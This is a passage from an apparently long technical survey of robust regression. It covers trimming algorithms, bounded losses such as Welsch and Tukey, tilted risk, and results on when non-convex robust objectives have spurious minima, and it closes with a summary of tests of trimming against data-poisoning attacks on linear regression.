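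Their solver uses branch and bound, which divides the possible solutions into groups and eliminates any group that cannot contain the best one. It examines at most order nᵖ⁺¹ groups, whereas the general worst case for earlier solvers of this type is 2ⁿ. For the earlier regressions with 5,000 examples and 20 features, nᵖ⁺¹ is about 10⁷⁸, so the solver's speed depends on eliminating almost all possible solutions early. No competing method came within 1% of the optimum on those problems in an hour, and earlier exact solvers handled roughly 100 examples and 10 features. Most people who trim therefore use a heuristic such as the alternating algorithm, so they care about where its fixed points are.

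### Guarantees for wrong labels

Theorems about trimming usually measure the distance to the true coefficients. These equal w* when there is no noise, and otherwise differ from it only by a sampling error that shrinks as n grows, so w* can stand for the true coefficients too.

Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, gave the first rigorous finite-sample analysis of the alternating algorithm for least squares, which they called TORRENT. They trace the idea to Adrien-Marie Legendre, who in 1805 advised rejecting equations with errors too large to be admissible and solving again with the rest. In their analysis, an adversary sees all the features, labels and noise before choosing which labels to change and by how much, but cannot change the features.

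Without noise, the error after a refit comes entirely from the wrong labels still in the kept set. At the next selection, an outlier can survive only by having a residual no larger than that of some discarded clean sample, and those residuals are small when w is near w*. Bhatia and colleagues combine these two facts to show that the overall size of the surviving label errors changes in each round by at most the factor

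(1 + √2)·Λ/λ.

Here Λ is the largest curvature, in any direction, of the total loss over any βn examples, and λ is the smallest curvature over any (1 − β)n examples. If the factor is below 1 and β is at least ε, the algorithm converges to w* exactly, at a linear rate. The condition requires that no small group of examples has too much influence on any combination of the parameters.

For estimating a single centre with equal curvatures, Λ/λ is β/(1 − β), so the condition holds for β up to 0.293, not far below the exact limit of 1/3. With Gaussian features the condition's limit is much lower, because an adversary can relabel the examples with the most extreme features. Bhatia and colleagues state the guarantee for β below 1/65, or 1.5%, although their written proof only covers β up to 1/190. With far more examples than features, the condition holds for β up to about 5.4%, so loose constants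 account for much of the shortfall.

In simulations, variants of TORRENT recovered w* with 40% of the labels corrupted. They did better when the corruptions were larger, because larger errors are easier to identify. The corruptions were independent random numbers added to randomly chosen labels, so they formed no alternative pattern. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how TORRENT would perform against an adversary that plants one.

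Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, follow the parameters themselves from round to round and include label noise of size σ. If the clean share is above a constant that they leave unspecified, and the algorithm keeps slightly less than that share, then

‖w′ − w*‖ ≤ κ‖w − w*‖ + c₁√κ·σ + c₂σ√(p log n / n),

for constants c₁ and c₂. (In this bound κ is a contraction factor, not the curvature ratio.) It is proportional to the largest curvature that the outliers remaining in the kept set could have, divided by the smallest curvature of any kept set. For arbitrary wrong labels κ is at most 1/2, so each round at least halves the distance to w* until the noise terms dominate. If the wrong labels are random, κ also shrinks as w approaches w*, because fewer outliers fit well by accident, and convergence speeds up.

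The last term vanishes as the dataset grows, but the middle one leaves an error of order σ. The method is therefore not guaranteed to be consistent, meaning its error might not go to zero with unlimited data. Shen and Sanghavi confirmed this in simulations with 100 features and random wrong labels, where the error under large noise stopped falling as they added samples. The error remains because some outliers always fall within the noise around the current fit, and trimming keeps them however many examples there are. No method can be consistent against an adversary who sees the data, but other methods can be when the wrong labels are random, so the remaining error in that case is a weakness of trimming.

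### Why a distant stationary point cannot balance

An error of order σ is a poor guarantee when ε is tiny, because it does not shrink as the outliers disappear. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) improves on it by bounding the distance to w* from any point where the algorithm could stop, without analysing the path it takes to get there.

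Their definition of such a point is broad. Let S be the (1 − ε)n examples that w fits best. Then w is a γ-approximate stationary point if moving from w straight towards w* reduces the loss on S, summed and divided by n, at a rate of at most γ. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which for Gaussian noise is the squared residual divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Every fixed point and every local minimum qualifies, even for γ = 0. The point where the alternating algorithm stops early also satisfies the definition. If the rate there were larger than γ, a suitable step towards w* would reduce the loss by at least γ²σ²/4, so the refit would have reduced it by at least that much and the algorithm would have continued.

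The argument is simplest when there is no noise, the stationary point is exact, and β = ε. Let uᵢ = xᵢ·(w* − w), the change in the prediction for example i if w moved to w*. The residual rᵢ of a clean sample then equals uᵢ. At a stationary point, the sum of rᵢuᵢ over the kept examples is zero. We scale the problem so that the squares uᵢ² sum to 1 over the whole dataset. Let a be the outliers' share of this total, and b the share of the discarded clean samples.

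The kept clean samples contribute 1 − a − b to the sum, all of it pulling w towards w*. The kept outliers have to cancel this. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their contribution is at most the square root of Σrᵢ² times the square root of Σuᵢ², with both sums over the kept outliers. The second factor is at most √a. The first is at most √b, because every kept outlier has displaced a clean sample with a residual at least as large. So a stationary point other than w* requires

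1 − a − b ≤ √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, and hence a + b ≥ 2/3.

The outliers and the discarded clean samples together make up at most a share 2ε of the dataset, so a false stationary point can exist only if some 2ε of the examples account for at least two thirds of the total of uᵢ². Well-spread features prevent this concentration when ε is small, which rules out a distant bad minimum. If the features are Gaussian, the uᵢ are too, whatever the direction from w to w*. The most extreme 2% of the examples then account for only 14% of the total, and the most extreme 21% account for two thirds. With far more examples than features and no noise, w* is therefore the only stationary point whenever ε is below about 10.5%, and the alternating algorithm reaches it from any start.

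This condition doesn't depend on the distance between w and w*. As w moves farther from w*, the clean samples' pull and the largest possible pull of the outliers grow in the same proportion, so outliers that are too weak to hold w in place close to w* are also too weak to do so farther away. The condition also doesn't involve the curvature ratio, which made the min-k guarantee empty for regression with several features. The trimming argument requires only that the features be well spread over the dataset as a whole.

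### What noise adds

With noise, a clean sample's residual is uᵢ plus its noise, and the argument needs a slightly stronger property that Awasthi and colleagues call resilience. A dataset is resilient if removing any fraction ε of its examples hardly changes its averages. The relevant averages here are of the products of features with one another and with the noise. For features with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the averages of the feature products change by order δ = ε log(1/ε), and those of the products with the noise change by order σδ. The logarithm appears because the most extreme examples have squared features roughly log(1/ε) times larger than average.

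Let D be the distance from the stationary point to w*. The clean samples pull with a strength of about D², and every opposing term is at most of order δD² or δσD. For some constant C this gives

D² ≤ Cδ(D² + σD).

If Cδ is at most 1/2, moving the D² terms to one side gives D ≤ 2Cσδ. So every approximate stationary point with γ of order ε/σ lies within order σ·ε·log(1/ε) of the truth. The factor ε log(1/ε) is 0.046 for ε = 1% and 0.007 for ε = 0.1%, whereas the earlier bounds stay at order σ. Awasthi and colleagues give σε as the best possible order, so this bound is within a logarithmic factor of optimal.

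The theorem still requires n to be at least of order p/ε², which for 10 features and 1% outliers is 100,000 examples times an unspecified constant. It also does not show that trimming is the best choice for linear regression. The best earlier bound that Awasthi and colleagues cite for wrong labels is σε√log(1/ε), which is slightly smaller than the theorem's. That bound is for regression with the Huber loss, which is convex, so bad minima were never a concern.

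### Why corrupted features break the argument

The bound on *a* relies on the outliers' features being a subset of the original, well-spread features. An adversary who can change features can bring *a* arbitrarily close to 1 with a single example.

For instance, let 99 clean samples have a feature of 1 or −1 and a label of 0, so that w* = 0. One outlier has both its feature and its label equal to M, so w = 1 fits it perfectly. Trimming discards one example. Starting from w = 1, it discards a clean sample, and the refit gives w = M²/(M² + 98). The outlier's residual is then 98M/(M² + 98), and each clean sample's residual has size M²/(M² + 98). If M is above 98, the outlier's residual is smaller, so trimming keeps the outlier. One outlier in a hundred examples therefore creates a bad fixed point at w ≈ 0.99, even though trimming discards as many examples as there are outliers. Awasthi and colleagues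 recover their bound by first filtering out examples with abnormal features, which requires knowing the covariance of the clean features.

### Counts, categories and other non-linear models

In a generalised linear model, the expected label is a fixed function of x·w, such as an exponential for counts or an S-shaped curve for yes-or-no outcomes. Shen and Sanghavi prove a one-round bound for such models, but only if the slope of that function stays between two positive constants. The S-shaped curve of logistic regression flattens at both ends, so it fails this condition unless the predictions are bounded.

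Awasthi and colleagues cover more cases, assuming the true coefficients are bounded. When each label counts the successes in m yes-or-no trials, the error is of order ε√(log(m/ε)·log(1/ε)/m). Ordinary logistic regression is the case m = 1, where the error is again of order ε log(1/ε). For Poisson regression, the standard model for counts, the error is of order ε·exp(√log(1/ε)), up to a constant in the exponent. This is larger than ε log(1/ε) when ε is small, but it still goes to zero with ε. The curvature of the Poisson loss increases exponentially with the prediction, so a few examples can dominate. The algorithm therefore discards the largest labels before it starts.

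*Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) tests trimmed logistic regression, which optimises the parameters together with a weight between 0 and 1 for each example. Ordinary logistic regression reached a test accuracy of 99.1% when trained on clean data, but only 89.3% after an adversary flipped 1% of the training labels. Trimming 5% of the corrupted training set raised accuracy to 98.4% and gave every flipped example a weight of zero. This was a single small problem, and the trimmed share was five times the outlier fraction.

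Recent theory for classifiers mostly studies methods that remove examples based on criteria other than their loss. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) uses polynomials to filter examples, for classes of functions that low-degree polynomials approximate well. The filtering handles an adversary that changes both features and labels, with guarantees that nearly match the best ones for label noise alone. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) places such filtering inside an online convex optimisation loop. Apart from a small set of clean samples removed at the start, each filtering step removes at least as many corrupted points as clean ones. These results extend robust learning to many non-linear classifiers, but they don't show that small-loss trimming alone has only good stationary points.

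### Several groups, several basins

Everything changes when the kept set is small enough for another group to fill it. In mixed linear regression, Theorem 8 of Shen and Sanghavi gives a guarantee for every group that is larger than the kept set. For Gaussian features, the fit converges to within a noise-dependent distance of group j's rule w_j if the starting point w₀ satisfies

‖w₀ − w_j‖ ≤ C·(distance from w₀ to the nearest other rule) − √(1 − C²)·σ.

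The constant C is at most 1 and is smaller when the algorithm keeps a smaller share of the data. If C = 1, the noise term disappears and each rule attracts every starting point that is closer to it than to any other rule. If C = 0.5 and two rules are at distance 1, the guaranteed region around each rule extends a third of the way to the other when σ = 0 and 16% of the way when σ = 0.3. It vanishes when σ is above 0.58. Noise is more harmful when the kept share is small because the other groups then supply many examples that fit the current w by chance.

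As in the earlier result on mixtures, the starting point determines which rule the algorithm recovers, whether or not that rule is the clean one. The size of the kept set makes this compatible with the result of Awasthi and colleagues. When an algorithm keeps 99% of the data, there can be only one separate group of that size, and any fit that favours a small minority must also accommodate many clean samples. If the kept share is s, fewer than 1/s separate groups can be larger than the kept set, so at most one can when s is at least one half.

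### When outliers are the majority

An adversary who sees the features can defeat any method once half the labels are corrupted, including one that trims half the data or more. In Bhatia and colleagues' construction for regression, the adversary picks another parameter vector w̃ and replaces half the labels with x·w̃. Half the examples then fit the true vector w* perfectly and the other half fit w̃ perfectly. The same kind of dataset would result if w̃ were the true vector and the adversary had picked w*.

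When only a share s of the data is clean, list-decodable learning handles this ambiguity by returning a short list of candidates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. The list must have room for about 1/s candidates, since the adversary can build that many groups of equal size, each with its own rule. Many restarts with a kept share slightly below s can generate the candidates, as they do for mixtures, although the theorem above does not rule out additional fixed points that match no group. Choosing from the list requires outside information, but a few examples with verified labels may be enough, because they only have to distinguish between a handful of models.

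A good fit to all the data doesn't show that a classifier is close to the truth either. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* allows an adversary to add any number of labelled examples, provided that some classifier in the class being learned fits nearly all of the combined data. Its proof that monotone functions are hard to learn in this setting uses a dataset that one monotone function fits perfectly, even though that function is far from the one that produced the clean labels.

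Regression can tolerate a majority of outliers if the label errors are independent of the features and the noise, because such errors tend to average out. Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019) show in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* that TORRENT can still fail in this case. Their example has a single Gaussian feature and w* = 0, with 1 added to 80% of the labels, and the algorithm keeps the best-fitting 20% of the examples. All the outliers have the label 1, so a line with slope w fits those whose features are close to 1/w, and refitting to them gives nearly the same slope. In the limit of many samples, this creates stable fixed points near w = 0.79 and w = −0.79, where about two thirds of the kept examples are outliers. The failure needs a poor starting point, since ordinary least squares on the full data would give 0.

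Their alternative sets the cut-off adaptively. It groups the examples into intervals by residual size and looks for an interval with few examples. It keeps every example below that interval and applies a slightly different random threshold to each example inside it. The randomness prevents the algorithm from settling at a bad fixed point. The final error is of order σ√(p/n)/(1 − ε), up to logarithmic factors, so the method is consistent. It tolerates an outlier fraction of up to 1 − c/log log n for some constant c.

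That fraction approaches 1 extremely slowly. For a million examples, log log n is only 2.6, so whether the guarantee holds when most examples are outliers depends on the unspecified constant c. The analysis also uses a fresh batch of data in every round. The method needs an estimate of the noise level, which Suggala and colleagues suggest choosing by cross-validation when no prior knowledge is available.

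## Bounded losses and the number of their minima

Trimming and the min-k rule select examples by comparing their losses. An example's weight can instead depend only on its own loss, which is available after a single draw. The objective is then a sum of transformed losses. But the transformation needs a scale that separates small losses from large ones, and the number of minima depends heavily on that scale.

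### Weights from the size of the loss

Suppose SGD minimises the average of ρ(fᵢ(w)), for some increasing function ρ, instead of the average of fᵢ(w). By the chain rule, the gradient for example i is

ρ′(fᵢ(w)) ∇fᵢ(w),

so each step is an ordinary SGD step multiplied by the weight ρ′(fᵢ(w)). Conversely, if a rule multiplies each step by some function of the current loss, integrating that function gives the ρ that the rule minimises.

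Unlike rank weights, weights that fall as the loss grows can leave the objective convex. For squared loss with error e and weight ρ′, the magnitude of an example's gradient with respect to e is proportional to ρ′·|e|, and the transformed loss is convex in e as long as this magnitude never decreases as |e| grows. The weight can therefore fall as fast as 1/|e|, as it does in the Huber loss beyond its threshold. A bounded loss cannot be convex, because it has to level off and its gradient must eventually shrink.

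Two bounded losses recur in the literature. Take f = e²/2, to avoid factors of 2. Tukey's biweight loss gives an example the weight (1 − e²/ξ²)² if |e| is below the cut-off ξ, and zero otherwise. The Welsch loss is

ρ(f) = s²(1 − exp(−f/s²)),

with weight exp(−e²/(2s²)), which falls smoothly and never quite reaches zero. Here s plays the role of the cut-off.

### One loss at several scales

In the example with nine values from −0.4 to 0.4 and one at 100, the Welsch objective is, apart from constants, −Σ exp(−(w − xᵢ)²/(2s²)). Its negative is a sum of identical bell curves of width s, one centred on each value, so the minima of the objective are the peaks of that sum.

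| Scale s | Minima |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | ten, one at each value |
| 1 | two, at 0 and 100 |
| 31 | one, at 0.06 |
| 100 | one, at 6.7 |
| no cut-off | one, at 10 |

At s = 0.02 the bell curves hardly overlap. At s = 1 the clean values share a minimum, but the outlier still has its own, which disappears only when s exceeds about 30. A larger s moves the remaining minimum towards the outlier.

More generally, let the clean samples lie at one point and a fraction ε of outliers at another, a distance D away. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the outliers have their own minimum once D/s exceeds 3.0 for ε = 20%, 3.3 for 10%, 4.1 for 1% and 6.1 for one in a million. This threshold depends only weakly on ε, whereas under the min-k rule with equal curvatures, ε alone determines whether the outliers have their own minimum. When outliers are rare, their minimum is shallow, about εs² below the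 surrounding plateau, compared with (1 − ε)s² for the clean minimum.

A small cut-off creates more local minima in regression. With p parameters, each set of p examples has a w that fits it exactly, and that w is a local minimum if the cut-off is too small to include any other example. With 100 examples and three parameters, there are 161,700 such minima.

### Reweighting, refitting and duality

The classical way to minimise such an objective is iteratively reweighted fitting. It computes the weights uᵢ = ρ′(fᵢ(w)) at the current w, minimises Σ uᵢfᵢ with those weights held fixed, and repeats. For concave ρ the objective cannot rise, because a concave function lies below its tangents. If w′ is the new fit, then

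Σ ρ(fᵢ(w′)) ≤ Σ [ρ(fᵢ(w)) + uᵢ(fᵢ(w′) − fᵢ(w))] ≤ Σ ρ(fᵢ(w)).

Refitting also works when all the weights are tiny. At s = 1 and w = 10, the least-squares solution, no value has a weight above 10⁻²⁰, so plain SGD barely moves. Refitting depends only on the ratios of the weights, so it still moves w to 0.34 in the first round and 0.02 in the second.

Black–Rangarajan duality, published in 1996, expresses the same idea as a single minimisation. Each example has an adjustable weight uᵢ between 0 and 1, and lowering the weight adds a penalty Φ(uᵢ). With a suitable Φ, minimising Σ [uᵢfᵢ(w) + Φ(uᵢ)] over w and the weights together is equivalent to minimising Σ ρ(fᵢ(w)) over w alone. The penalty again comes from the tangents to ρ, since each tangent is a line uf + Φ(u), and ρ(f) is the lowest value that any of these lines takes at f. For the Welsch loss, Φ(u) = s²(1 − u + u ln u), so the penalty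 is 0 at full weight and s² when an example is discarded.

The objective is therefore a lower envelope of weighted sums, like the min-k surrogate. Unlike that surrogate, it has infinitely many pieces, which can join into a smooth peak where the average step is zero. The min-k surrogate of convex losses never has such a peak.

The original duality applies to squared residuals. Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, point out that applying it directly to a classifier would mean squaring the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which makes little sense. Their version uses the loss itself and requires ρ to be concave, with a slope that starts at 1 for small losses and tends to 0 for large ones. They alternate between updating the weights and taking gradient steps on the weighted loss. Every few rounds they also reset the cut-off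 so that the average weight equals the expected share of clean samples. If the weights are all 0 or 1, this amounts to trimming, so samples are again selected by the rank of their loss rather than by its value.

Their experiments include reconstructing a scene from images in which outliers had corrupted 80% of the training pixels. The convergence theory is less reliable. Their theorem for plain SGD guarantees that it reaches nearly the clean optimal value if the steps are small enough and the outliers' effect on the gradient stays bounded. That effect is bounded in the ten-value example, but SGD settles around 10. The guarantee holds only if the outliers' gradients also cancel on average, which they assume only in a separate lemma about variance.

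### Tilted and truncated losses

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average loss by

(1/t) log((1/n) Σ exp(t·fᵢ(w))),

where the tilt t is a number that the user chooses. A positive tilt emphasises large losses, and a tilt near zero gives the ordinary average. For a negative tilt, the gradient is a weighted average of the individual gradients with weights proportional to exp(−|t|fᵢ(w)). These are the Welsch weights with s² = 1/|t|, rescaled to add up to 1. The two objectives have the same minima, because each is an increasing function of the other, but the rescaling keeps the tilted steps from shrinking on the plateau.

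*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) proves that under negative tilt, the gap between the tilted risk on the training data and the true risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any loss with finite variance, even an unbounded loss. It also bounds the effect of outliers in training. These results concern the value of the objective and do not rule out bad local minima.

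When training uses one example at a time, the rescaling removes the robustness, because the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the ordinary loss. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) identifies this problem and modifies the objective to preserve the tilt. Training on the Welsch loss directly also avoids the problem. With batches of k examples, the tilt still works, and when it is very large and negative, the step is the same as under the min-k rule.

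The truncated loss min(f, c) is even simpler to train with SGD, which takes an ordinary step if the sampled example's loss is below c and otherwise skips the example. By duality, minimising this loss is equivalent to trimming with a fixed penalty of c for each discarded example, the version of trimming that Meng and colleagues solve exactly. Truncation creates kinks where an example's loss crosses c, but these are ridges, like those of the min-k surrogate, so no local minimum forms at them.

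### Why the expected loss can have a single minimum

A non-convex objective may still have only one minimum. To see when, we can separate the population risk (the expected loss on a fresh example) from the sample risk (the average loss over the n training examples).

The Welsch loss gives a simple formula for the population risk. Suppose the features are independent standard Gaussians and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². At distance D from w*, the prediction error is Gaussian with variance D² + σ², so the population risk is

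s²(1 − s/√(s² + σ² + D²)).

This risk increases with D in every direction, so w* is its only stationary point. It is still non-convex, because it curves downwards once D exceeds √((s² + σ²)/2). A small s adds no minima to this risk, and the many minima at small cut-offs come from the finite sample.

The same reasoning works for other losses. Let ψ(e) be the derivative of the transformed loss with respect to the error, and let h(z) be the average of ψ(z + noise) over the noise. If the noise is symmetric and independent of the features, the slope of the population risk along the line from w* to w has the same sign as the average of h(z)·z, where z = x·(w − w*). So w* is the only stationary point if h(z) is positive for every positive z and the features vary in every direction. According to *Statistical Inference for High-Dimensional Robust Linear Regression Models via Recursive Online-Score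 Estimation* (Zheng and Xue, 2025), it is enough for the noise to have a positive density that decreases away from zero.

That noise can include outliers of any size, but the condition excludes outliers that follow a pattern of their own. If a share ε of the examples follows a second linear rule at distance D from w*, with the same features and noise, the population risk is a weighted sum of two such functions. The second rule has its own minimum once D/√(s² + σ²) exceeds about 3.6 for ε = 20%, 5.3 for 10% and 16.7 for 1%. More data does not remove this minimum. The thresholds are higher than those for two centres, again because clean samples with small features have small losses at any w.

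### From the population to the sample

*The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) proves that, under certain conditions, the sample risk has the same shape as the population risk. Under smoothness and tail conditions, their gradients differ by at most order √(p log n / n) at every w in a bounded region, where p is the number of parameters. The same bound holds for their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives.

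Both bounds are necessary. Away from w*, the population gradient is larger than the bound on its difference from the sample gradient, so the sample gradient cannot be zero. Near w*, the population gradient is close to zero, so the gradient bound alone would allow a cluster of small minima. The Hessian bound rules these out because the sample risk must curve upwards wherever the population risk does so by a clear margin. If the Hessian of the population risk has no eigenvalue near zero at any stationary point, the stationary points of the two risks match one to one, minima with minima and saddles with saddles. For robust regression with a suitable loss and noise distribution, the sample risk therefore has a single local minimum once n exceeds a constant times p log p.

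The constant depends on the loss, including its cut-off. With a small cut-off, few examples have any weight near w*, so averages over them are noisy and the required n is larger.

When most coefficients are zero, far fewer examples are enough. For a penalised version of the problem with s₀ non-zero coefficients, Zheng and Xue show that all stationary points are close to the true coefficients once n exceeds a constant times s₀ log p, and that the minimum is unique once n exceeds a constant times s₀ log² p. Their simulations used 500 examples with 1,000 features, and a tenth of the noise terms had a standard deviation of 5 or 10 instead of 1. With Tukey's loss, their nominal 95% confidence intervals covered the true coefficients 94% to 97% of the time. The average interval length stayed at about 0.21 when the outliers' standard deviation rose from 5 to 10, while the least-squares version of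 the method gave intervals whose average length rose from 0.34 to 0.60.

Loh (2015), in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*, assumes less about the landscape. If ψ is bounded and the loss has enough curvature within a fixed radius of the truth, every stationary point inside that radius has an error of the best possible order, even if other stationary points exist outside it. Gradient descent started inside the radius stays there and converges at a linear rate. Loh finds such a starting point by first minimising the convex Huber loss.

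The Huber solution already has an error of the same order, so the second stage can improve only the constant. This can still be worthwhile when the noise is heavy-tailed. For example, the non-convex Cauchy loss gives the maximum-likelihood estimate when the noise follows a Cauchy distribution. Loh notes that leverage points still need separate treatment.

### Larger outliers and the Welsch estimator

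Hammouda, Ndaoud and Seghouane (2025), in *Robust Regression Under Adversarial Contamination*, apply the two-stage approach to the Welsch loss. They assume an adversary who sees all the data and can change a share ε of the labels by any amount. In their plots of the loss for a two-parameter regression, larger outliers widened the region of spurious minima and moved it farther from the global one. The same happens in the ten-value example. Moving the outlier from 100 to 1,000 moves its minimum too, and the scale needed to remove that minimum rises from about 30 to about 300.

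Their Theorem 1 describes where the sample risk is strictly convex. A data point adds upward curvature if its error is below s and downward curvature if its error is above s. According to the theorem, the risk is strictly convex wherever a large enough share of the errors is below s/√2, and this share can be very small when there is plenty of data and few outliers. This cannot be right in general, because in the Gaussian example without noise, the risk curves downwards at distance s from w*, although 52% of the errors there are below s/√2. For the risk to be strictly convex in this example, the share would have to exceed 68%.

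The method needs convexity only near w*, where most errors are small. Hammouda and colleagues choose s so that the risk is strictly convex in a ball of fixed radius around w*, provided n exceeds a constant multiple of p plus the number of outliers. They start from the least absolute deviations fit, which minimises the sum of absolute errors. This minimisation problem is convex, and its solution lies in such a ball with high probability.

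Their error bound makes the trade-off in s explicit. Apart from sampling error, the distance to w* is at most of order

s·ε′·√log(1/ε′),

where ε′ is the share of examples that are either outliers or clean samples with noise above s/√2. A large s increases the first factor, because outliers can pull harder before the loss levels off. A small s increases the second, because the method treats ordinary noise as contamination. If the noise has only a finite variance, the best s is proportional to 1/√ε and the error is of order √ε, up to a logarithm. For noise with Gaussian-like tails, a constant s gives an error close to order ε. In practice they choose s by cross-validation, scoring each value by the median error so that outliers in the validation data don't distort the choice.

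Very large outliers make the landscape harder to search but improve the estimate, because these outliers have almost no weight near w*. Hammouda and colleagues prove that the contamination term disappears for such outliers. With 10,000 examples and 10 features, their sufficient condition requires outliers several hundred times larger than the typical noise, ignoring an unspecified constant, but they say the condition can be relaxed. In 10,000 simulated datasets with 10% outliers, the Welsch estimator had much less bias than the Huber estimator. With 20% outliers, it was only slightly better than estimators that use other bounded losses.

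### Counting the minima

In *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, Montanari and Saeed (2026) reduced the requirement that n exceed a constant times p log p to a constant times p. They count the local minima that a random dataset produces on average, instead of bounding the largest discrepancy between sample and population.

The count uses the Kac–Rice formula. In one dimension, let g(w) be the slope of a random function. The expected number of points with zero slope is

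∫ (density of g(w) at 0) · E[|g′(w)| given g(w) = 0] dw.

A slope that crosses zero steeply is near zero over only a short interval, and the factor |g′(w)| corrects for this so that each point counts exactly once. With many parameters, the determinant of the Hessian replaces g′, and restricting the expectation to Hessians without negative eigenvalues excludes saddles and maxima.

When n and p grow in proportion, the expected number of minima at distance D from the truth is at most about exp(−nΦ(D)), for some rate function Φ. Where Φ is positive, the expected number is exponentially small, and so is the chance that any such minimum exists. If Φ is positive except at a single distance, all the minima must be at about that distance. Montanari and Saeed call this rate trivialisation. It does not imply that the minimum is unique, because several minima could be at almost the same distance, but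 they expect that it is.

Their corollary for Tukey's loss covers minima within a fixed distance of the truth. It requires mild conditions on the noise and a positive average second derivative of the loss at every error level up to that distance. These minima then all have nearly the same error once n/p exceeds a constant that depends on the distance and the cut-off ξ. Farther out, the loss is nearly flat and may have other minima, but their training loss is clearly higher.

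Montanari and Saeed's simulations used ξ = 1 and noise of about ±0.35, with 2% of the errors ten times larger. The constants in their proof are so large that their explicit sufficient condition requires more than 1,200 examples per parameter in this setting. A heuristic argument puts the true threshold at about 5 examples per parameter, and the simulations support this lower figure. When Montanari and Saeed ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each dataset, the runs ended at the same point above the predicted threshold and at different points below it. The outliers were symmetric and independent of the features, so the threshold doesn't apply to outliers with a common pattern.

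In *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) proved that, in the same regime, the global minimum's training loss and distance from the truth converge to values given by a few equations in six unknowns. The result holds under a stability condition that physicists call the replicon condition, which a non-convex loss can satisfy. Montanari and Saeed's predicted threshold is the ratio n/p at which the corresponding condition fails.

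The proof combines a lower bound on the training loss with an algorithm that attains it. The algorithm starts from a noisy copy of the true parameters, so it can be used to describe the minimum but not to find it in practice. Vilucchio and colleagues tested Tukey's loss under contaminated Gaussian noise, and it gave a lower error than the Huber, Cauchy and squared losses when each was tuned. They added a small term that makes Tukey's loss grow again for very large errors, because the proof requires it. The comparison is good evidence that bounded losses are worth using in this setting if training finds the global minimum.

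### When a kink traps the sample

All these arguments that a good population landscape carries over to the sample rely on a smooth loss. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026) proved in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* that it can fail to carry over without smoothness, even on clean data.

Robust phase retrieval aims to recover a vector w*, up to its sign, from the squares (a·w*)² for known random Gaussian vectors a. The objective is the average of |(a·w)² − (a·w*)²|. Its population version has minima only at w* and −w*, and every other stationary point has a direction that leads downwards. But for any fixed dimension d of at least 4, the probability that the sample version has a spurious local minimum stays above 0.136 as the number of measurements n goes to infinity. The expected number of spurious minima grows at least as fast as n^(d/2 − 1).

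For a one-dimensional example of how this happens, let the sample risk be −w² + ā|w|, where ā is the average of n standard Gaussian numbers. The population risk is −w², which has a maximum at 0. But ā is positive with probability one half, and then ā|w| exceeds w² for 0 < |w| < ā, so the sample risk has a sharp minimum at 0. More data makes this minimum narrower and shallower but no less likely. A smooth random disturbance could not create such a minimum when n is large, because its effect on the curvature would vanish as n grew.

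The kinks in this example point downwards, like that of the absolute value. The result does not apply directly to truncated smooth losses, whose kinks point upwards and cannot hold a minimum, or to the Tukey and Welsch losses, which have no kinks. It does apply when a non-linear model is made robust by replacing squared errors with absolute ones, which is a common method. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work showed that a slightly smoothed version of the phase retrieval objective has a good sample landscape.

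The spurious minima may also have little effect on training. In four dimensions, Wang and colleagues found at least one spurious minimum in more than half of the datasets they generated, which had 12 to 64 measurements each. But in 100 dimensions, a gradient method with added noise usually recovered w* once there were more than about four measurements per dimension, even when it started close to the region where, according to the proof, the spurious minima lie.

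## Outliers with small loss, and weights chosen by spread

Trimming, min-k sampling and bounded losses treat a small loss as a sign that an example is clean. But a leverage point can distort the fit and still have almost no loss at that fit, and coordinated outliers can do the same even if none of them is extreme. Other methods ignore the size of the losses and search for directions in which the data or the gradients spread out too much.

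### One error of units

Suppose 100 clean samples have features of 1 or −1 and labels equal to their features, so w* = 1. One more record should have had a feature and a label of 1, but someone entered the feature in grams instead of kilograms, so it is 1,000. Least squares through the origin gives

w = (100 + 1,000)/(100 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0011.

The fitted line is almost flat, and every clean sample has a squared error of about 1. The outlier's prediction is 1.1 and its label is 1, so its squared error is 0.01, the smallest in the dataset.

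The leverage of example i in this kind of regression is hᵢ = xᵢ²/Σxⱼ², its share of the total squared feature size. Its residual at the least-squares fit is 1 − hᵢ times its residual under a fit to the other examples. A fit without the outlier would miss the outlier's label by 999, but 1 − h is only 0.0001 here, so the outlier's residual in the full fit is about 0.1.

Trimming one example gets stuck near this fit, as it did near the earlier outlier with an extreme feature. The min-k rule ranks the outlier first, and a bounded loss gives it the largest weight. The Huber loss fails from any starting point because, with a threshold of 1, the outlier's gradient can be as large as 1,000, while the gradients of the 100 clean samples add up to at most 100. Clipping whole gradients at 1 works much better, giving w = 0.99, but clipping becomes less effective when there are many features and many outliers.

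### Poisoning tests of trimming

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, tested trimming against deliberate attacks on linear regression. Their defence, TRIM, is the keep-and-refit algorithm, with or without a penalty on large coefficients. Their strongest attacks use gradient ascent to adjust planted examples so that they maximise the error of an ordinary regression trained on the combined data. The researchers trained models to predict warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with planted examples making up 4% to 20% of the training data. The attacks multiplied the mean squared error of undefended models by up to 156. With TRIM, the error was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in most experiments.

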